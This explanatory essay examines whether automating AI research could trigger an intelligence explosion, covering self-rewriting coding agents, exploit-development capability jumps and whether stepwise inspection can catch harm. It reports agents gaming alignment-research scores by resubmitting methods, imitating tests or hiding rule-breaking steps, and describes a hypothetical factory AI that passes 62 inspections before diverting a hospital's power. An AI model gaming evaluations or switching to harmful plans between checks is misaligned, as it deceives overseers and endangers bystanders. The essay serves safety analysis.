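The balance between these two forces depends on a number called *r*, the returns to research effort. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* defines *r* as the number of times capability doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. The definition uses total effort because today's technology builds on all earlier work. Doubling a lab's staff doesn't immediately make its technology twice as good.

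Capability here usually means the efficiency of the software, for example how many AI researchers of a given quality can run on the same computers. Suppose AI does all the research, so that the effort per month grows in proportion to capability. After each doubling of capability, the next one needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much effort as the last, but the system supplies effort twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes

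2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the one before.

| *r* | Length of each doubling, relative to the last | Time for ten doublings if the first takes a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 53 years |
| 1 | 1 | 10 years |
| 1.5 | 0.79 | 4.4 years |

Ten doublings are about a thousandfold gain. With *r* = 1.5, the formula gives infinitely many doublings in under five years. That is impossible, so *r* must eventually fall below 1, and nobody knows how much progress is possible before it does.

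An *r* below 1 doesn't guarantee slow progress either, because progress could start very fast before it slows down. If automation cut the first doubling from a year to a month, ten doublings at *r* = 0.7 would take only about four and a half years. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one leading developer's computers could do the work of at least millions of researchers if AI systems matched expert researchers and cost no more to run than current systems. Leading developers now employ thousands.

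### How large is *r*?

Researchers estimate *r* by comparing how fast software improved in the past with how fast research effort grew. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates that the computing needed for a given AI result fell about 2.5-fold a year. Research staff at leading labs grew about 2.4-fold a year. These rates are almost equal, so the estimate of *r* is just above 1.

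The table shows this alongside a figure for chess programs from *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) and two estimates from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025). The ranges are 90% or 95% intervals.

| Software | Estimate of *r* | Range | Length of each doubling, relative to the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 | 1.15 |
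| Running language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 0.96 |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 | 0.87 |
| Training language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 | 0.72 |

Only one of the four ranges lies entirely above 1, and the data behind it are weak. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting published papers on language, which leaves out ideas from other fields. For example, language models use "residual connections", a technique inspired by work on computer vision. Counting more of academia, where effort has probably grown more slowly than in the labs, would raise the estimate.

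Other errors push the estimate up. Labs' computing power grew rapidly during the years the data cover, and some algorithms bring large gains only on large computers. As Chan and colleagues point out, part of the apparent software progress may therefore come from hardware, and *r* would be lower if computing power stopped growing.

Chan and colleagues calculate that if Ho and Whitfill's central estimates held after full automation and nothing else got in the way, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. Their calculation implies that doubling the number of researchers multiplies their output by about 2.6, which is hard to believe, since researchers often duplicate each other's work. If output only doubled and *r* stayed the same, the tenfold speedup would take nearly two years, so this assumption matters fairly little. The value of *r* matters much more. The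 evidence fits both 1.4 and 0.9, but at 0.9 progress would never speed up after the initial burst.

### Can more researchers make up for a lack of computers?

The formula counts only researchers as research effort. AI research also needs computers to run experiments, and software can't build more computers.

Ho and Whitfill estimate that about two-thirds of research spending at a leading lab goes to computing. In a standard economic model, doubling the number of researchers on a fixed set of computers then multiplies research effort by only 2^(1/3), a 26% increase. Even with their highest estimate, *r* = 1.89, each doubling of capability needs 44% more effort than the last. Each doubling therefore takes about 15% longer than the one before, so the loop slows down.

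This conclusion depends on how well researchers can replace computing, for example by choosing experiments more carefully. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when computing became much cheaper relative to wages. If labs buy a lot more computing per employee in response, researchers and computing are good substitutes. The *elasticity of substitution* is the percentage by which computing per employee rises when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing. If it is above 1, extra researchers can make up for a fixed supply of computing. If it is below 1, the shortage of computing eventually stops the acceleration, however many researchers there are, unless new ideas get easier to find.

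Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of 2.58 with a model based on the computing power available for research, and −0.10 with a model based on how many experiments a lab can run at nearly the size of its largest AI models. Those experiments get more expensive as the AI models grow. A negative elasticity is impossible in theory, but the second estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra large experiments.

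Whitfill and Wu had only 27 data points, one per company and year, and had to assume that labs always used a third as much computing for research as for training. That assumption makes the number of large experiments constant, so the second result could be badly wrong. Much depends on whether small experiments predict what works at full size. The changes that autoresearch found carried over to a network with twice as many layers, but both networks were tiny compared with leading models.

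Tadepalli sets experiments aside and considers a different bottleneck, the research tasks that AI can't yet do. In this model, progress feeds on itself only if AI both gets more efficient at the tasks it can already do and takes over new ones fast enough. If AI only gets more efficient, the tasks people still do limit the pace of research. For example, if AI did 90% of the work instantly and people did the other 10% at their old pace, research would go only ten times faster. If AI takes over more tasks without getting more efficient, the same computers have to do more work.

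Tadepalli uses the length of task that AI can complete, which has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, to estimate how fast AI takes over tasks. With each doubling, AI takes over roughly 60% of the remaining work. That rate is about three times as fast as the loop needs, while efficiency, at 1.07, is barely sufficient. When Tadepalli varied all the inputs at random within their plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49% of cases, and in another 37% only efficiency fell short. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an intelligence explosion. The figure reflects how little can be concluded from the data, and a shortage of computing for experiments could still block the loop even when both conditions hold.

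### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Some self-improvement loops already run on a small scale. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the *Gödel machine*, a program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the rewrite will help. Such proofs are infeasible for almost any useful change to an AI system, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test.

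Their system improves coding agents. Each agent consists of a language model and a *scaffold*, which is the program around the model that gives it instructions and tools. The agents rewrite their own scaffolds in a repeated cycle:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. High scores raise an agent's chance of becoming a parent and a large number of children lowers it, but every agent has some chance.
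2. The parent reads the records of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code. The result is a new agent.
3. The new agent attempts 10 coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it goes on to more tasks, and only the most promising agents take the longest tests.
4. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

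On SWE-bench, where agents fix problems in existing software projects, 80 rounds raised the best score from 20% to 50%. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The individual changes were modest, such as letting agents view part of a file instead of all of it, or try several solutions and pick the best. Two of the steps leading to the best SWE-bench agent lowered the score, so a greedy search would have rejected them.

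Zhang and colleagues also ran the system with parts removed. Without the archive, each new agent came from the most recent one that still worked, and the search made very little progress on SWE-bench. This version continued from the latest agent even when it was worse than an earlier one, so a greedy search, which always returns to the best agent so far, might have done much better.

In the other comparison, Zhang and colleagues had the original agent write every edit, so the agents improved but the editor didn't. Scores rose early on and then levelled off, while the full system kept improving. Better editors therefore seem to have found improvements that the original editor missed. But the full system's rise from 20% to 50% over 80 rounds gives little sign that later gains came faster than earlier ones.

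### What a frozen model leaves out

The language model inside these agents never changed, so the last agent had the same knowledge of programming as the first and only made better use of it. The rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive were also fixed. Zhang and colleagues suggest that agents could one day rewrite the program that trains their model, but they left this for later work because of the computing it would need.

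*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes scaffold changes as faster and easier to reverse, and model changes as slower but more lasting. The estimates of *r* mostly concern progress from model changes, so a loop that edits scaffolds provides little evidence about those estimates.

A frozen model also limits how much a better scaffold can help. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (Zhou, 2026) describes a system in which one frozen model rewrites both its scaffold and the strategy it uses for rewriting. Scores rose by 15 to 39 percentage points on four text-based games of moderate difficulty, but didn't improve on a much harder game. Zhou attributes this to the model being too weak for that game and the scores giving it too little information. If every version fails, the search has no way to pick out the more promising ones.

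Improvements to a scaffold sometimes carry over to other models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model, scored 59.5% with the scaffold that the Darwin Gödel Machine had evolved on SWE-bench, compared with 19% with the original scaffold. But the scaffold evolved on Polyglot raised the scores of two other models by only about one percentage point, so it may mostly have made up for weaknesses of the model it evolved with.

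### Picking better parents and making better edits

An agent's own score is an unreliable guide to how good its descendants will be, a usual difficulty with stepping stones. A variant, the *Huxley Gödel Machine*, therefore rates a possible parent by combining its results with those of all its descendants. Suppose one agent passed 6 of 10 tests but its descendants passed only 30 of 100, while another passed 4 of 10 and its descendants 60 of 100. The Darwin version would tend to favour the first agent and the Huxley version the second. The Huxley version also adjusts how it splits its budget between testing existing agents and creating new ones.

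*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps this way of choosing parents but changes how agents edit themselves. In the earlier versions, an agent looked at one failed attempt at a task and tried to fix the cause. The Mendel version adds two kinds of edit. An agent can compare its attempts at two different tasks, which helps it tell a recurring weakness from a one-off failure. It can also compare its attempt at a task with that of an agent from another branch of the archive and adapt whatever the other agent did better. This is a little like sexual reproduction, except that the agent works out which trait to adopt and writes its own version.

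The Mendel version raised the Polyglot score of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a small, freely available model, from 50.8% to 93.3%, again without changing the model. This reduced the share of unsolved tasks by a factor of about seven. The same scaffold reached 96.9% with a different model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. These scores aren't comparable with the Darwin version's 30.7%, because the models are much newer and the search started from a far higher score.

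Liu and colleagues also prove that their comparisons make an edit more likely to fix a real fault. Their proof assumes an additive landscape, in which no fix makes another harmful. In Prime Intellect's speedrun entries, old components became harmful as new ones were added, so the comparisons may help less where changes interact.

### How much AI research can AI do?

A full loop would need AI systems to do the research behind new models, and they now do a growing part of it. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for its own research and development, which show that the share of work AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. As Tadepalli describes, Anthropic divided the work into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by staff time and rated how far AI had automated it. It published only the overall shares, so outsiders can't check the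 ratings. OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some of the company's debugging tasks that take experienced researchers hours or days to complete.

Doubling an agent's success rate on single tasks can increase its success rate on longer projects by a much larger factor. Suppose a project consists of four tasks whose outcomes are independent. An agent that succeeds at a quarter of such tasks would finish all four without help about 0.4% of the time, and one that succeeds at half would do so about 6% of the time.

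Choosing what to test is another part of research, perhaps the most important one if computing is scarce. Chan and colleagues report that in some situations AI systems already predict more accurately than human experts which research ideas will work and which next steps are worth taking. A lab that learns twice as much from each experiment needs half as many, so this skill could partly make up for a fixed supply of computing. But the skill may not carry over to experiments the size of the largest training runs.

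*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes a search close to plain hill climbing. Agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, such as deception or flattering agreement with the user. Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the small model for about half an hour, received a score on several safety tests and tried again. Agents could see each other's results. Methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities didn't count.

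The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the original score and a perfect one. They also improved results on tests the agents had never seen and worked on larger models. Chen and colleagues compared them with ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. On average, the agents overtook the best human idea after about six hours.

The researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, however, while the agents tried dozens or hundreds of methods. The comparison is therefore better evidence of the value of repeated testing than of who has better ideas. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't help them, so a good first guess seems to matter little when a search can easily make many more. An agent also cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

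In most of these experiments the agents improved much smaller models than the one they ran on, so their successes didn't make them better researchers. One early test came closer to a loop. Agents based on Claude Sonnet 5 trained an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8 on about 2,400 examples. The trained model's scores on the ten behaviours approached those of the version Anthropic released.

### Do faster tasks make a faster loop?

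None of these results measures *r*. The Mendel version's 96.9% leaves almost no room for a successor to do better, so the test may not show whether improvement is speeding up or slowing down.

Scores can also rise because agents cheat, which makes progress look faster than it is. Chen and colleagues caught agents cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs and excluded those runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance, and others built training data to imitate the tests or hid a step that broke the rules.

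An agent's score can show a real improvement that doesn't speed up the search. One of the Darwin Gödel Machine's improvements was to attempt each task several times, which uses more computing per task. If an agent solves more problems only because it uses proportionally more computing, it gets no more research done on a fixed set of computers. Zhou cites work that found some evolved scaffolds did no better than the original agent given more attempts. A fair test of self-improvement would give the original and modified agents the same amount of computing.

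Even large gains on some tasks may speed up research only a little overall. If AI did that 26% of Anthropic's work instantly and everything else went at the old pace, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast. AI also speeds up some of the remaining work, so the true figure could be higher. Chan and colleagues still judge that the gains are not yet large enough for the loop to sustain itself, though they think newer systems are probably approaching that level.

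Some steps may not speed up at all. Training a leading model can take three months or more, which allows about four generations a year if each run starts after the last one ends, however quickly AI comes up with ideas. Developers can get around this by training a finished model further or by finding methods that need shorter runs, though nobody knows how much either will help. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing their progress. This would directly test how much computing power limits progress, but an experiment at the scale of the largest models would need as much computing as training one.

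## Have small training steps already produced dangerous capabilities?

The agents in the last two sections searched by editing programs. Training, which is also a local search, produced the language models inside those agents through a long series of small updates. It is therefore the most direct test so far of whether small steps keep an AI weak.

### Training as a local search

A network's behaviour depends on its *parameters*, the internal numbers that training adjusts. *Gradient descent* takes a batch of examples, calculates how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly, and then moves all the parameters at once:

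new value = old value − *η* × slope,

where *η* is the learning rate. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI described in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and took roughly 94,000 updates to train. Each update moved a typical parameter by less than 0.0001. The loss fell from nearly 11 to below 2, an average of about 0.0001 per update, and most of the fall came early.

Calculating all 175 billion slopes takes only about three times as much computing as measuring the loss once. A random step of the same length as a gradient step would go almost entirely sideways, as in Fisher's geometric model. Even if it pointed downhill, it would typically lower the loss only about 1/400,000 as much.

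Gradient descent can take steps that increase the loss. Each batch is a small sample of the data, so an update can make the model worse on the rest, and training usually keeps the update without checking. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues found in 2021 that even when every update uses all the data, the loss often goes up and down from step to step while falling over longer periods. The proofs that some local searches take exponentially many steps cover only searches that reject every worsening step, so they don't directly apply to gradient descent.

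### Why training rarely gets badly stuck

A local peak in the score is a *local minimum* of the loss, and researchers long worried that networks would get stuck in bad ones. In 2014 Yann Dauphin and colleagues argued that in large networks, most points where the slope is zero but the loss is still high are *saddle points*, which curve upwards in some directions and downwards in others. A local minimum can't curve downwards in any direction. If each direction independently had a 50% chance of curving upwards, only about one in 10^30 of these points would be a local minimum in a network with just 100 parameters. Real directions aren't independent, but the idea is the same as in Fisher's reply to Wright about peaks in many dimensions.

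In 2018, Itay Safran and Ohad Shamir found that small networks often got stuck in bad local minima, but that slightly enlarging the networks made this much rarer. A network with spare capacity can solve the same problem in many ways. In 2016, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained networks on images with random labels, and the networks still learned almost every label.

Good solutions also tend to be connected. In 2018, two teams found curved paths between separately trained networks along which the loss barely rose. These low-loss regions resemble the neutral networks that let evolving molecules change without losing fitness.

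Developers of large language models now worry more about the speed and stability of training than about getting stuck in local optima. They usually stop training when their computing budget runs out, while the loss is still falling slowly. Doubling both the number of parameters and the amount of training text removes about a fifth of the avoidable loss, according to a widely used 2022 estimate from DeepMind.

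None of this guarantees that training will find a particular skill. Suppose a network has to learn whether certain positions in a string of zeros and ones contain an odd number of ones, without knowing which positions count. Shai Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues showed in 2017 that the slopes gradient descent follows are almost the same whichever positions count, so they give it hardly any guidance. But Noam Wies and colleagues showed in 2022 that networks can learn this task if the training examples include the intermediate results. As in the Avida experiment, having intermediate results to build on can matter more than the size of the steps.

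### From small updates to superhuman play

After training a language model on text, developers use *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts tasks and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. A common method, *proximal policy optimisation*, keeps each update small because the attempts come from the model as it was before the update, and they become less reliable for choosing further changes if the model changes too much. Typically, once an update has made a successful action 20% more likely, the method does not reward making it likelier still.

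This limit resets every round. An action that the model takes once in 1,000 attempts can become nearly certain after 38 rounds if its probability grows by 20% per round. Getting a first success is often harder, because training can't reward an action that the model never tries. Developers can restrict the total change by penalising distance from the original model. DAPO, a 2025 method for training models to reason, omits this penalty because its developers saw no need to keep the model near its starting point.

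AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, is an early example of small updates adding up to superhuman ability. It learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi from the rules alone, without studying human games. Its network judged positions and suggested moves, and training repeated a cycle:

1. Before each move, AlphaZero looked ahead through about 800 simulated continuations. This usually led to a better move than the network would have picked on its own.
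2. It played complete games against itself in this way.
3. Gradient descent adjusted the network slightly, so that it better predicted the moves chosen after looking ahead and the results of the games.

AlphaZero became better at chess than Stockfish, one of the strongest programs of the time, after 300,000 training updates, which took about four hours on thousands of specialised chips. In a later match of 1,000 games, the fully trained version won 155 and lost 6. Stockfish is several thousand points above random play on the Elo chess rating scale, so an average update added about a hundredth of a point. A player with an advantage that small would need about 70,000 games to expect one point more than an even score, so no practical test could have picked out the update that made AlphaZero superhuman.

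Board games suit this method unusually well because every game has a clear result and AlphaZero, by playing against itself, always had an opponent about as strong as it was. Self-play can still leave weaknesses. In 2022 Tony Wang and colleagues trained a program to exploit one in KataGo, a superhuman Go program that had learned in a similar way. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo.

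### A leap in hacking ability

The clearest evidence of a dangerous capability comes from computer security. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its model Claude Mythos Preview only to selected companies and open-source developers, so they could start securing important software before similar models became widely available. A main reason for the limited release was the model's skill at developing *exploits*, which turn a flaw in a program into a working attack. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, call this skill a step-change over earlier models.

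Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to exploit software flaws. They attribute the skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which also made the model better at fixing flaws. An earlier model, Opus 4.6, produced two working exploits for a set of Firefox flaws in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 when Anthropic repeated the experiment. In another test, the models had one try at each of about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs. Mythos Preview gained complete control of a program ten times, and Opus 4.6 never did.

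Outsiders can't check what the training included, and "not explicitly" doesn't rule out a lot of relevant practice. A model that learns to find and repair bugs also learns much of what an attacker needs. The choice of training tasks still seems to matter. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Claude Opus 5* that Opus 5 is weaker at hacking partly because Anthropic avoided relevant training. Anthropic reports that any hacking skill another model, Sonnet 5, has probably comes from its general abilities. Leaving out targeted training may therefore reduce the skill without removing it.

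The research group Epoch AI's June review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), combines about fifteen tests, mostly of exploit development, into one scale. On that scale, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

It is less clear that Mythos Preview was much better at *finding* flaws. In May 2026, the number of serious flaws recorded at 21 organisations was 262% above the 2025 level, but spending on the search had also risen sharply, with Anthropic providing up to $100 million in credits. In curl, a widely used and heavily checked program, the model found one minor flaw, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than earlier tools. Epoch AI concludes that the model's main advantages here are probably fewer false alarms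 and better judgement of which flaws are serious.

How surprising the leap was depends on what the model is compared with. Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Mythos #3* that the model fits the trend once you account for its larger size and the time since earlier models. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that the model was a step up in a field that was already improving fast. Two years earlier, the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks.

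Later models soon caught up. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published with the model in September, states that Opus 5.5 equals or beats Mythos 5.1, a successor to Mythos Preview, on every hacking test the card covers.

### How can smooth training produce a sudden skill?

The increase from 2 exploits to 181 can be consistent with seven months of progress, even though it looks much larger, because an attack, like the research projects in the previous section, may need several steps to succeed in a row. Cheng and colleagues were most concerned that Mythos Preview could combine the parts of an attack into a complete one.

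Suppose a task has 20 independent steps, and each new model halves the chance of failing at any given step.

| Model | Chance of failing at each step | Chance of completing all 20 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 40% | 0.004% |
| Second | 20% | 1.2% |
| Third | 10% | 12% |
| Fourth | 5% | 36% |
| Fifth | 2.5% | 60% |

In 100 attempts with each model, a developer would probably see no successes from the first and about one from the second. The fourth model would succeed in more than a third of attempts, even though the rate of improvement on single steps stayed constant.

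Researchers disagree about how many of the sudden jumps in language models' skills come from the way those skills are measured. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues listed dozens of "emergent abilities", tasks on which smaller models did no better than guessing and larger ones suddenly did well. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the choice of metric often creates the jump. Scores on addition, for example, can rise suddenly when models get credit only if every digit is right, while the same answers show steady progress when each correct digit earns credit. In one large collection of tests, more than 92% of the apparent emergent abilities occurred under two metrics, neither of which gave partial credit.

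Schaeffer and colleagues give a good reason to doubt that something sudden happened inside the model, but a sudden rise in successful attacks is still real. An attacker who completes 19 of 20 necessary steps usually gains nothing, so an all-or-nothing score is often the right measure of danger. Partial-credit scores are more useful for forecasting because they can show progress before the first complete success.

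Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found in 2024 that, even under continuous metrics, performance on some tasks stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell below a certain value. Changes inside a network can be abrupt too. In 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues found that, within a short period of training, language models develop components that continue patterns from earlier in a text. The loss curve has a small bump during that period.

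Most such changes would be hard to see in the loss, which averages over everything the model predicts. If 10,000 skills contributed equally to the total improvement in the loss, learning one of them completely in a single burst would produce only 0.01% of that improvement.

Gradual internal changes also precede some seemingly sudden gains. Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a small network that first memorised examples of a type of addition and later, apparently suddenly, learned to solve new ones. Its method for solving them had been forming gradually before its answers to new examples improved. But the team could measure this only because they had already worked out how the finished network did the calculation. Nobody can yet do that for most skills of a large language model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists, as one limitation of its assessment of misaligned AI, the possibility that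 relevant capabilities change suddenly with scale.

### Biology is less clear

Anthropic uses two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, a model at the lower threshold, CB-1, can meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A model at the higher threshold, CB-2, could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

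It has become harder to rule out that models have reached the higher threshold. When Anthropic released Mythos 5, it said its judgement was much less clear than for earlier models, and it thought the version without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that Anthropic launched the public version, Fable 5, with almost all biology questions blocked.

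In November 2026 Anthropic judged that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, had not reached CB-2 either. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from an exercise in which teams used the model to work on difficult scientific problems. Graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. But no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model was often wrong about which ideas were new and which details mattered. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's judgment but doubts that such exercises would reveal a step change in advance.

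MCNAIR, an outside reviewer of the Mythos 5.1 decision, points out that these judgements also depend heavily on tests with people. If the participants don't know how to use a model well, it will look weaker than it is.

In the best public experiment on beginners, AI models helped much less than their results on written biology tests would suggest. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete a set of practical tasks. About half, chosen at random, could use leading AI models as well as the internet, and the rest could use only the internet. The models' safety filters were off.

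Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance, but the trial had too few successes to rule out a large effect. The 95% interval for AI's effect runs from cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6.

The AI group did get further. A larger share of them reached 21 of the 22 stages that Hong and colleagues tracked, and they were somewhat more likely to succeed at growing cells, the easiest of the core tasks. But they rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and the models often gave wrong answers on a task that required detailed genetic information. Help with early stages may be an early sign that completion rates will rise, but it could also mean that hands-on skill remains the obstacle.

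The trial doesn't contradict Anthropic's CB-1 judgement, which concerns models released about a year later and people with some technical background. It is better evidence of how much mid-2025 models could help beginners than of how much current models can help people with training.

Models may have advanced further in hacking than in laboratory work partly because computers can check hacking attempts quickly. Carlini and colleagues note that automatic tools can reliably tell real flaws of a certain type from false alarms, so a model can try an attack, see the result and try again with little effort. Laboratory work takes days and depends on manual skill.

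### What else did the work?

The small updates that trained Mythos 5.1 drew on a lot of existing knowledge. Anthropic says the model learned from public web pages, other datasets and text generated by other AI models. Public writing includes decades of work on software flaws and how to fix them, so the model didn't have to rediscover most of it. AlphaZero is stronger evidence that small steps can produce superhuman skill without human examples, but it practised with the exact rules of each game.

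People also made large changes between models. Mythos Preview is a larger model than Opus 4.6, not the same model after more updates. Increasing a model's size changes the landscape, because a larger network has more parameters to adjust and can reach different solutions. The rise from 2 exploits to 181 is therefore poor evidence of how far small updates could have taken Opus 4.6. Nobody knows how much of the rise came from the larger size and how much from better data or training methods.

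Each training run still consisted of a huge number of small updates. Developers could have trained Mythos Preview in much the same way even if they had been required to keep every update as small as it is now. Limits on model size, training data or total compute would have been more likely to stop them.

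## Can small, checked steps still end in harm?

An AI can cause harm without gaining any new skill. An AI that runs a factory may always have been able to cut off a neighbour's electricity, and the harm starts when it first has a reason to do so. The reading-group proposal therefore needs a separate test of whether a series of small steps can end badly even if people inspect every step and find nothing wrong. Other members of the group raised three problems.

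### When the harmless plan stops being the easiest

One member imagined a harmless strategy that works only up to a certain level of output and a harmful one that works better above it. The AI would pass every inspection while using the harmless strategy, then switch to the harmful one between two inspections.

Suppose a factory AI must raise output by 1% each round and always picks the plan that takes the least computing. An ordinary improvement takes 10 hours of computing in the first round and 5% longer each round after that, because the easy ideas run out. Diverting electricity from a nearby hospital would take 200 hours of computing in any round.

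| Round | Ordinary improvement | Diverting electricity | Output afterwards (start = 100) | Inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 hours | 200 hours | 101 | passes |
| 30 | 41 hours | 200 hours | 135 | passes |
| 62 | 196 hours | 200 hours | 185 | passes |
| 63 | 206 hours | 200 hours | 187 | fails |

The first 62 inspections all correctly pass the AI's plans. An inspector who treated these rounds as a random sample could conclude with 95% confidence that the chance of harm per round is below 5%, but in round 63 it is 100%. The inspector gets no warning from the earlier inspections because they cover only plans that the AI has already had a reason to choose.

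Smaller targets do help. If each round had to add only 0.5%, an ordinary improvement would take about half as long, but diverting the electricity would still take 200 hours. The AI would then switch to diverting electricity only after output had more than doubled.

Planning one round at a time helps even more. Fifteen rounds of ordinary improvements take over 200 hours, so an AI planning that far ahead would divert the hospital's electricity in the first round if it could supply all 15 gains. Planning one round at a time delays the harm by 62 rounds but doesn't prevent it.

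If people check only after the AI acts, the hospital has already lost power. If people must approve each plan first, they can refuse it, provided they realise where the electricity comes from. One reply in the thread adds that programmers must inspect the strategies the AI is considering as well as its output. If the AI had listed every plan it compared, the programmers would have seen the hospital in round 1.

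### When no small step helps

Another member expected the AI to reach a local peak eventually. It would then have to think much harder about how to cross a valley, which would push it into the long-term planning that the proposal is supposed to avoid. An unusually long search wouldn't alert anyone, because searches would already have been getting longer.

Improvements take longer to find as a search goes on, even on an easy, additive landscape, where each choice affects the score independently. Suppose 50 of 100 on/off choices are wrong and the AI flips one choice at random in each test. It needs two tests on average to find the first improvement and 100 to find the last, so a fiftyfold slowdown is normal.

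The rest of the argument is too strong. An AI with a one-step goal can report that it found no improvement. It can also escape many local peaks without long-term plans, for example by testing pairs of changes, as Fable 5 did in the speedrun. The pressure to plan further ahead is more likely to come from developers, who gain nothing from a system that has stopped improving. They may allow longer searches, larger steps or temporary losses, all of which make the next plan harder to inspect.

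### Safe because it is weak

A third member agreed that an optimiser is safe if it is weak enough, but pointed out that people then lose the benefits of a stronger one. In the factory example, a limit of 100 hours of computing per round would stop the AI after 48 rounds, with output up 61%. The AI would never divert the electricity, but it would also miss 14 further harmless improvements. The developers would have to choose the limit without knowing that the harmful plan takes 200 hours.

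A limit on each answer may also fail to limit the system that uses the answers. *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* describes a fictional language model with no goals of its own, no memory between questions, and at most about ten seconds' worth of human thought per answer. A user asks it how to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, in a better way. The model outputs a short program that prompts the model for ideas, prompts it again for code to carry out each idea, and runs the code. The user reads the program and decides not to run it. In the story, running it would have created a program that grew into a large self-improving system, although the model itself never changed.

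This is fiction, and the disaster requires the model to write very reliable code. But people now routinely run language models in loops of this kind, as with the coding agents described earlier. Anyone who counts on a model being too weak to cause harm therefore has to test the whole loop.

### Small compared with what?

The factory AI switched to a different kind of plan, but harm can also build up from steps that are all alike. Suppose a rule lets each step increase the water a factory takes from a river by 1% of the latest amount. After 100 steps, the factory can be taking about 2.7 times the original amount (1.01^100). Capping the total increase across all steps at 1% of the original amount would prevent this buildup.

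Research on *side-effect penalties*, which reduce an AI's reward when it changes things unrelated to its task, has found problems with the second rule, even though it seems clearly better. In 2018 Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind compared several reference points for these penalties in small simulated worlds. In one, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry person while a robot has to reach a goal. A penalty for any difference from the starting state gives the robot a reason to take the sushi off the belt, because the person would change the world by eating it.

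Comparing the world with what it would have been like *without the robot* solves this problem but creates another. In a second simulated world, the robot earns a reward for rescuing a vase that is about to fall off the belt. The vase would have broken without the robot, so after collecting the reward, the robot puts it back on the belt to reduce the penalty.

Alexander Turner and colleagues compare each action with doing nothing *at that step*. Once the robot has rescued the vase, doing nothing leaves it safe, so the robot has no reason to put it back. But this reference point moves with every step, as in the first river rule.

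| Reference point for a 1% limit | Most that 100 steps allow | Typical problem |
|---|---|---|
| The state just before each step | 2.7 times the original | Small changes build up |
| The original state | 1.01 times the original | The AI may block changes made by others |
| The state without the AI | 1.01 times what it would have been | The AI may undo its own useful work |

A moving reference point is less risky with a penalty on change than with a limit on each step. An AI that tries to keep its total penalty low has a reason to avoid making 100 small changes. A limit of 1% per step doesn't account for the accumulated change, and neither does an AI that considers only the next step's penalty.

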